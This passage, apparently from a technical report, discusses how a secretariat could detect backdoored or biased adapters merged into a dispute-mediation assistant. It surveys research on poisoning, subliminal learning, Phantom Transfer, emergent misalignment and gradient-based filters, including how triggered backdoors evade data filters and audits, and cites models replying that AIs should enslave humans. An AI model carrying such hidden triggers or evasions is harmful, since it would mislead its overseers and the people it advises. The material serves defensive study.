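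Screening submissions separately cannot be enough, however good the individual checks, because the combined model's behaviour depends on the other adapters, the coefficients and the merging rule. A screener who looks at one adapter sees none of these. The secretariat has to test the exact model it will release, and test again if it later drops a community or changes a coefficient.

A submitted model can also cause harm in a subject covered by another contributor's model. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, the dishonest contributor supplied a model for everyday objects, but the trigger worked on pictures of cars. With a larger version of CLIP, the trigger succeeded on 0.4 per cent of pictures in the separate car model and on 85 per cent after merging. The contributor of the car model would not have found the problem by testing it alone. Similarly, an adapter declared to be about farming advice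 might change how the assistant mediates disputes.

### What the tests cost

The secretariat can repeat its audits on the combined model, rebuild the model without each contributor in turn, or let the contributors test it on their own cases. The following costs assume an audit based on the short list of local parties, which takes 300 conversations per model:

| Check | Models built | Conversations |
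|---|---|---|
| Audit of the combined model | 1 | 300 |
| Leaving out one contributor at a time | 11 | 3,300 |
| Leaving out every pair as well | 56 | 16,800 |
| Contributors' own tests, 50 cases each | 1 | 500 |

Running the base model as a control adds 300 conversations, or 500 in the last row. Building the models takes only arithmetic, so nearly all the work is running the conversations and judging the answers.

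### Repeating the audits

The combined model has no declaration of its own, and it shouldn't match any one community's survey. On elders or lenders, the secretariat can only check that the model's position falls within the range of the contributors' positions. Bias toward the estate is easier to test because none of the ten declarations mentions the estate, so the combined model should favour it no more than the base model does.

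Dilution makes a surviving tilt hard to measure, though. Suppose averaging reduces the hill community's tilt from 28 points to 2.8. The secretariat could detect the original tilt, at twice its standard error, with about 50 disputes behind each percentage. It would need nearly 5,000 to detect the diluted tilt, because an effect a tenth as large takes a hundred times as many tests. The smaller tilt still matters, because if 1,000 disputes a year involve the estate, it would win about 28 more of them. The secretariat should therefore look for slight tilts in the separate adapters, where they are strongest, and use the audit of the combined model mainly to find strong effects that didn't appear in the adapters.

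A clean audit still can't rule out a trigger that nobody tried. In a scheme with many rounds, the audit may also come too early, as it would have in the CHORUS experiment. When an audit does find something, it doesn't identify the source.

### Leaving out one contributor

To find the source, the secretariat can build ten more models, each from nine adapters, and compare them with the full one:

effect of a contributor = behaviour with all ten − behaviour without that contributor

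This method takes a lot of computation to search for unknown faults, but much less to trace a known one. If the audit has found 20 prompts on which the combined model clearly favours the estate, running them on ten reduced models takes 200 answers. In the earlier example, removing the adapter with a push of 40 brings the score from 2 back to −2, and the assistant makes the estate share the water again.

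The comparison fails when two adapters carry the same hidden change. With two pushes of 40 among ten adapters, the score is 6. Without one of them, the average is over nine and the score is

−2 + 40/9 ≈ 2.4

so the settlement stays the same whichever adapter the secretariat leaves out. It would have to remove both, and there are 45 pairs to try. If the estate controls three adapters, there are 120 possible trios. Testing every combination of ten adapters would take 1,023 models.

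A large effect doesn't prove dishonesty either, since a declared rule about water could also cause it. If a behaviour arises only from a combination of adapters, removing an honest partner's adapter may stop it just as well as removing the dishonest partner's. If the fault was already in the base model, it may remain whichever adapter is removed.

The method also conflicts with secure aggregation. Anyone who has the sum of all ten updates and the sum of nine can subtract one from the other to get the missing update, which the encryption is supposed to conceal.

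### Letting contributors test the result

Andreina, Marson and colleagues (2020), in *BaFFLe*, designed a check that is compatible with secure aggregation because it examines only the combined model. In each round of federated learning, the server sends the new model to ten randomly chosen clients, along with a series of recently accepted ones. Each client runs them on its own labelled pictures and calculates, for every class, how much the error rate changed from one model to the next:

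change = error rate of the earlier model − error rate of the later model

If the latest changes are inconsistent with the previous ones, the client votes against the new model. The server discards the new model and returns to the last accepted one when enough clients object, usually five of the ten.

Andreina and colleagues tested this on two image tasks, sorting small photographs and reading handwriting. In the first, the backdoor made the model classify cars in front of a striped background as birds. None of the voting clients had pictures that triggered the backdoor, so they could notice only its side effects on ordinary pictures. With 20 past changes for comparison, the clients caught every attack in both tasks and wrongly rejected at most 3 per cent of clean models. A server that tested with its own data also caught every attack, but it wrongly rejected 11 to 19 per cent of clean models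 in the photograph task.

The miss rate depended heavily on the number of past changes in the history. With ten, the clients missed every attack in the handwriting task. With 30, they missed between 20 and 60 per cent of the attacks in the photograph task. Each figure is based on at most 15 attacks, so even if the clients missed none, the true miss rate could be 18 per cent. When an attacker adjusted the backdoor to pass the test on its own data, the clients still missed at most 11 per cent of attacks, probably because the attacker couldn't predict the effects on everyone else's data.

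The attack was also crude, with a single client trying to replace the whole combined model in one round. Pawlak and colleagues' backdoors barely changed overall accuracy after an ordinary merge. The clients might not notice side effects that small, although an overall average can hide a change in one class.

With a history of 20 changes, each vote requires each of the ten clients to run 22 models, or 220 tests per round. The river scheme has a worse problem, because a one-off merge has no earlier accepted models to compare with. The communities would have to compare the combined model with the base model and judge for themselves whether its answers had become worse. Every community could object to something, since an average of ten sets of values matches none of them exactly.

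The communities' tests would still add local knowledge that the secretariat lacks. The farmers downstream would bring letters about blocked channels without being prompted, and they would recognise a settlement that favours the estate. But a vote could override their objections. If the bias harms only two of the ten communities, their two objections fall short of a quorum of five, and the estate would also have a vote for any adapter it controls. The secretariat would do better to investigate each objection by running the disputed letters on the base model and the ten reduced models to see whose adapter changes the answer.

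## Inspecting training data and combining several checks

The secretariat has worked without the contributors' training data. If it accepted only models submitted with their training data, it could read the examples, run software that removes suspicious ones, and repeat the training to check whether it produces the same model.

Reading training data works best when the reviewer knows what to look for. Suppose the hill community submits 3,000 examples. A reviewer may find no fault with any single settlement, but can use the word "estate" from the model comparison to decide what to count. In this invented dataset, 60 settlements have the estate upstream, and 54 of them (90 per cent) leave its intake untouched. With other upstream parties, the figure is 40 out of 80 (50 per cent). The secretariat can then ask the community about those 60 settlements. Without a lead, it could have a language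 model rate every example, but Lamerton and Roger tried this on conversations that encouraged violence, which are far easier to notice than a generous settlement.

### Filters that use gradients

A filter can calculate each example's *gradient*, the change that training on that example alone would make to the model's weights, and look for unusual gradients without judging the examples' content.

Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *ProtegoFed*, built such a filter for honest contributors who may have picked up poisoned examples from users or public datasets. It runs once, before training:

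1. Each contributor calculates every example's gradient for one small adapter matrix in the last layer and converts it into frequencies, much as image compression does. Examples that teach a fixed response tend to stand out at low frequencies.
2. Software sorts the contributor's examples into groups, and the contributor sends the server only the average of the largest group.
3. The server sorts these averages in turn and sends back the average of the largest group as a reference point.
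4. Each contributor sorts its examples again with the reference point included, and keeps those that fall into the same group as the reference point.

In the main tests, Zhao and colleagues divided question-and-answer datasets among 25 contributors and poisoned a tenth of the examples. ProtegoFed found 92 to 100 per cent of the poisoned examples and reduced the attack success rate to zero in all 16 tests. In the test where it found 92 per cent, about a quarter of the examples it removed were clean, and these made up 3 per cent of all clean examples. On data with no poisoned examples, filtering reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point.

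GradSentry, a filter by Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, scores each example separately. It takes the gradient of the matrix that produces the model's word scores and splits it into directions with strengths σ₁ to σ₁₆, as in the weight comparison. If pⱼ is the share of the total strength in direction j, the score is

−(p₁ log p₁ + … + p₁₆ log p₁₆) / log 16

The score is 0 if one direction accounts for the whole gradient, 0.25 if two directions share it equally, and 1 if all 16 share it equally. Poisoned examples score higher, perhaps because they train the model on both the ordinary task and the planted response. The filter sets its threshold at the dip between the low scores and the high ones, or at 0.7 if there is no clear dip.

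Zhao and colleagues report that GradSentry detected every poisoned example in all 16 of its main tests and took 20 to 50 milliseconds per example. On clean data, it kept 97.2 per cent of the examples on average, but only 89.4 per cent in the worst dataset. An honest community with 3,000 examples would lose about 85 at the average rate and 320 at the worst. Losing these examples is a milder mistake than excluding the community, unless most of them are about its own customs.

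The two papers share a first author and test the same four kinds of trigger. Every trigger leads to the same planted sentence, which invites the reader to click a link, whereas a hundred tilted settlements have no such sentence in common. When Zhao and colleagues let one trigger lead to any of four responses, ProtegoFed found only 62 per cent of the poisoned examples, and nearly three-quarters of what it removed was clean. The backdoor succeeded only 0.75 per cent of the time in that test, and they argue that hiding from the filter weakens an attack. This may hold for backdoors with a planted text, but a contributor who wants settlements to lean one way doesn't need any particular text to appear. GradSentry withstood one attempt to make poisoned examples look ordinary, and Zhao and colleagues leave stronger attempts to future work.

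### Repeating the training

A contributor may submit different data from what it used to train its adapter. The secretariat can check this by training the base model on the submitted examples and comparing the result with the submitted adapter.

The weights will rarely match exactly. Training starts from random values in one of the adapter's two matrices and takes the examples in random order. Even if the contributor supplies the settings for both, different processors may add numbers in a different order and round them differently, and these differences grow during training. The secretariat should therefore compare the models' behaviour, and repeat the training several times to learn how much the results vary by chance.

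Suppose three repeats show tilts towards the estate of 2, 5 and −1 percentage points, while the submitted adapter shows 28. Either the contributor used other data or it trained the adapter in a way it hasn't declared. If the repeats instead show 26, 27 and 30, the tilt comes from the data. A match therefore shows that the submitted data is enough to produce the behaviour, but not whether the behaviour is acceptable.

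The secretariat could then retrain the model without the 60 settlements that involve the estate. If the tilt disappears, those examples caused it, and the community can explain them or withdraw them.

The secretariat could also discard every submitted adapter and merge the adapters it produces by repeating the training itself. Contributors then couldn't set weights directly and would be limited to the weaker, data-only backdoors in Kaneko's theorem. The secretariat would have to choose the random numbers used in training, since Goldwasser and colleagues showed that a backdoor can be hidden in them even when the rest of the training is honest.

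Repeating the training three times for each of ten communities takes 30 runs, which is feasible for small adapters in a one-off merge. In a federated scheme with 100 rounds, the same policy would take 3,000 shorter runs. Some honest contributors will also fail the comparison because they have lost their settings or an earlier version of their data.

### Examples that look harmless

Several experiments show that people often can't tell from training examples what a model will learn. If they could, repeating the training and reading the data would together be close to a complete check.

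In 2025, Cloud and colleagues discovered subliminal learning, the effect behind the cat-loving model in the ADL tests. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) repeats the experiment. A "teacher" model with a preference for a particular animal continues sequences of numbers. The researchers discard every answer that contains anything except numbers, then train a "student" model on 10,000 of the rest. When asked about its favourite animal, the student may then name the same one as the teacher. In one test, the share of the student's answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9 to 50.4 per cent.

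According to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), the effect is most consistent when teacher and student derive from the same model. A community scheme meets this condition because everyone starts from the same base model, which a contributor can easily use to write examples.

Nief and colleagues consider the effect fragile. It was strongest at an intermediate adapter size, which varied by animal, and it disappeared when they trained all the model's weights. It also depended on the *system prompt*, the standing instructions placed before a conversation. The wolf model's 50.4 per cent fell to 12.9 per cent when they removed the system prompt it had trained with. This fragility is only partly reassuring, because the river scheme accepts only adapters, and a preference that depends on one system prompt could easily go undetected in a test that uses another.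 The secretariat should test each adapter with both the prompt from its training data and the one the offices will use.

A preference that is invisible in the data may still be detectable in the weights. Nief and colleagues found that, in smaller adapters, the strongest direction of the update accounted for most of the effect. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports identifying such traits from the adapter's update alone, without access to the data. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes work that checks a whole dataset by looking for the signal in its average representation inside a model, which doesn't require any single example to look odd.

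In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) obtained an effect similar to the one seen with number sequences, using ordinary instructions and short, sensible answers, such as a converted temperature. The model that wrote the answers had a hidden preference for a person, a country or a religion, and the researchers removed every answer with a recognisable reference to its favourite. Models trained on the remaining answers, including models from other families, often named the same favourite.

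They then tried to clean the data. One defence was a language model that knew the target and how the attack worked, and another rewrote every answer. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 named the target when asked for its favourite in 50 ways:

| Target | Examples the informed judge flagged | Target named, no real defence | After the informed judge | After rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 1.4% | 64% | 66% | 44% |
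| Ronald Reagan | 2.3% | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| Stalin | 2.8% | 33% | 22% | 8% |
| United Kingdom | 5.8% | 50% | 56% | 44% |

With only 50 questions, differences of a few points mean little, but models trained on clean data almost never named the targets. A judge without the description did worse than chance, flagging at most 1.2 per cent of the poisoned examples but 7.8 per cent of a clean dataset. The examples looked harmless to Draganov and colleagues, but they didn't formally test human reviewers.

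The strength of the effect depended on the share of affected examples, not their number. This gives a dishonest contributor, who controls a whole dataset, an advantage over someone who slips a few examples into a public one. However, naming a favourite is very different from mediating a dispute, and the study doesn't show that such a preference would bias a settlement.

Questioning the finished model was more successful. Direct questions raised suspicion in every evaluation of a model with the plain version of the attack, but also in 30 per cent of evaluations of a clean model. Draganov and colleagues also made a version in which the model's liking appeared only when the prompt concerned a particular politician. The data defences they tried did not stop this version, and direct questions were much less effective at detecting it.

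In an *inductive backdoor*, which Betley and colleagues described in December 2025, a model learns the trigger and the behaviour by generalising from its training examples, so neither has to appear in them. Something similar could happen without anyone intending it. If a community's examples honour the founders of the mill, the school and the market, a model might infer that the founders of the estate deserve the same deference. Draganov and colleagues ran their filters on two of Betley and colleagues' datasets. A judge that was told what to look for found every relevant example in both, while a comparison of word frequencies found all of them in one and none in the other. These datasets are therefore easier to filter than Draganov and colleagues' own, at least for a judge with that information.

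Training can also spread a narrow fault to unrelated subjects, an effect that Betley, Tan and colleagues call *emergent misalignment*. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. On a set of questions unrelated to code, the model then gave misaligned replies 20 per cent of the time, such as saying that AIs should enslave humans. The original model gave none, and neither did a model trained on secure code. When the training data included flawed code only alongside a trigger, the model gave misaligned replies only when the trigger was present, so questions without it didn't reveal the misalignment.

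Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that such a trigger can arise without anyone planting it. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were harmful fish recipes. It gave no misaligned answers to standard questions, but when the same questions mentioned the sea or fishing, between 1.4 and 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned in the three examples they report in detail. When a fifth of the training data was insecure code and the rest was ordinary chat, the rate of misaligned answers was below 0.4 per cent on standard questions and 22.3 per cent when the system prompt resembled the coding examples. Further training on 10,000 harmless conversations didn't remove the problem.

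The faulty examples are visible in this case, and a competent reader would object to a harmful recipe. But the reader can't see how far the fault will spread. The data still shows which subjects and formats to put into the test questions, as it did for Egler and colleagues' auditor.

### The privacy cost

Inspecting the hill community's data would expose its quarrels, debts and family disputes to the secretariat. Removing the names wouldn't help much, because everyone in the valley knows who fell out over which channel. The people in these records may never have agreed to let a district office see them, and the estate would have an obvious interest in the contents.

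Reading only a sample reduces the exposure slightly. If one example in a hundred is bad, the secretariat has to read about 300 to be fairly sure of seeing one (the rule of three).

ProtegoFed keeps the training examples with the contributor. The server receives only averages that correspond to no real example, which Zhao and colleagues chose because earlier work had reconstructed training examples from gradients. But the contributor runs the filter, so a dishonest contributor can skip it or send a false average. The method therefore protects a community against data that somebody else has tampered with, but it doesn't protect anyone against the community's own trainer. To check the trainer, an outsider has to see the data. One compromise is for a reviewer whom both sides trust to read the examples and repeat the training on the community's premises, and take away only the results.

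### What a flag means

Suppose 100 communities submit adapters and two of the submissions are malicious. A check detects 90 per cent of malicious submissions and has a false positive rate of 5 per cent. On average it flags

2 × 0.90 = 1.8 malicious submissions

98 × 0.05 = 4.9 honest submissions

Only 1.8 of the 6.7 flagged submissions, or 27 per cent, are malicious. The check is still informative, because a flag raises the probability that a submission is malicious from 2 to 27 per cent, and a pass lowers it to 0.2 per cent. But a secretariat that excluded everyone it flagged would exclude nearly three honest communities for each dishonest one.

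The share of flags that are correct depends heavily on how common cheating is, which nobody knows in advance. If 10 of the 100 submissions were malicious, the same check would flag 9 of them and 4.5 honest ones, so two-thirds of the flags would be correct. A lower false positive rate also helps. With two malicious submissions and a false positive rate of 1 per cent, 65 per cent of the flags would be correct.

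### Combining two checks

A second check with the same error rates can make the screening stricter or more lenient. The secretariat can flag a submission if either check objects, or only if both do. In the table, "independent" means that failing one check makes a malicious submission no more likely to be caught by the other, and that the same holds for false alarms. "Shared" means that both checks make their mistakes on the same submissions:

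| Rule | Malicious flagged, of 2 | Honest flagged, of 98 |
|---|---|---|
| One check | 1.80 | 4.9 |
| Either check, independent errors | 1.98 | 9.6 |
| Both checks, independent errors | 1.62 | 0.2 |
| Either or both, shared errors | 1.80 | 4.9 |

If the two checks make independent errors, 87 per cent of the flags are correct when both checks must flag a submission. The second check adds nothing if it makes the same errors as the first. It could even do harm if one malicious design defeats both checks but their false alarms fall on different communities. In that case, flagging a submission when either check does so still catches 1.8 malicious submissions, but the number of honest ones flagged rises to 9.6.

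Most real pairs of checks lie somewhere between. If each misses a share m of malicious submissions, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, both miss a share

m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)

With m = 0.1, this is 1 per cent when ρ is 0, 5.5 per cent when ρ is 0.5, and 10 per cent when ρ is 1.

The correlation between the checks' errors is hard to know, because a contributor who expects both checks will look for a submission that passes both. The triggered version of Phantom Transfer comes close: it survived the data filters, and questioning the model afterwards largely failed to detect it. Errors can also coincide on submissions from honest communities, because several checks may work poorly on a rare language. Checks that use different evidence are more likely to make independent errors. For example, the model-diffing methods failed in complementary ways.

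Zhao and colleagues tested such a combination. With FreqFed, which compares updates, attacks still succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time in 13 of 16 tests where poison was spread through every client's data. ProtegoFed handles that case but can't stop a client that ignores it, so the team tested the two together, with up to 40 per cent of clients malicious and some poisoned data on the honest ones. ProtegoFed still found over 99 per cent of the honest clients' poisoned examples, and adding FreqFed removed the backdoor from the combined model. The backdoors again had fixed responses, so the result is better evidence for combining checks than for how they would handle a tilted settlement.

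The secretariat could reduce the work by running a quick check on all 100 adapters and using paired disputes and repeated training only on the seven or so that it flags. This amounts to the "both" rule, so it would let through about a fifth of the malicious submissions even if the checks' errors were independent. Running the slower checks on a few randomly chosen adapters that passed would provide some evidence of what the quick check misses.

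### Responses short of exclusion

Most flags may be wrong, so the secretariat needs an alternative to rejecting flagged adapters. The best-tested option is to remove the suspicious examples and train on the rest, as both gradient filters do. Zhao and colleagues point out that discarding a whole update wastes the clean data behind it. However, removing examples requires access to the data and works only if the filter finds the right ones.

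The secretariat can also ask for an explanation of the tilt, and it should ask the members as well as the trainer. A good answer includes something the secretariat can test, such as the rule about who dug the first channel. If the answer is only that the trainer "used standard data", the secretariat can repeat the training to check whether that data is enough to produce the tilt.

While the question is open, the secretariat could admit the adapter with a smaller coefficient. In the earlier example, a push of 40 at a coefficient of 0.1 changed the settlement. At 0.02, the score is

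−2 + 0.02 × 40 = −1.2

and the estate has to share the water. A push of more than 100 would still succeed, and an honest community's respect for elders would also enter at a fifth of its normal strength. Xu and colleagues tested something close to this when they clipped long updates, which greatly improved their filter, but they applied the limit to every accepted update and not as a response to a flag.

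Delayed admission avoids both problems for a time. The secretariat releases a model built from the other nine adapters and adds the tenth once it has an answer. Merging again takes little compute, though the new model needs its own tests. The delay should have a fixed limit, because until the tenth adapter is added or rejected, the offices will advise the hill community with a model that contains none of the community's values. BaFFLe uses a tested form of delay, returning to the last accepted model, but this holds up everyone's changes at once.

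A community with unusual values also needs to be able to appeal to people who didn't make the first decision, including some who know its customs. This panel should see the declaration, the flagged words or examples, and the disputed settlements. The secretariat can keep its unused test questions secret, but it can't fairly ask a community to respond to a score alone. Suppose the panel clears nine in ten honest communities and wrongly clears one in five malicious ones. Of the 6.7 flagged submissions, 0.5 honest and 1.4 malicious ones would remain excluded.

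Those two rates are guesses. CHORUS, AlignIns and FedGraph drop a flagged update without asking its contributor to explain it, so their results don't measure how well an explanation or an appeal separates honest communities from dishonest ones. An organiser could measure this in a trial by planting a few tilted adapters among real submissions and recording which submissions the panel clears.
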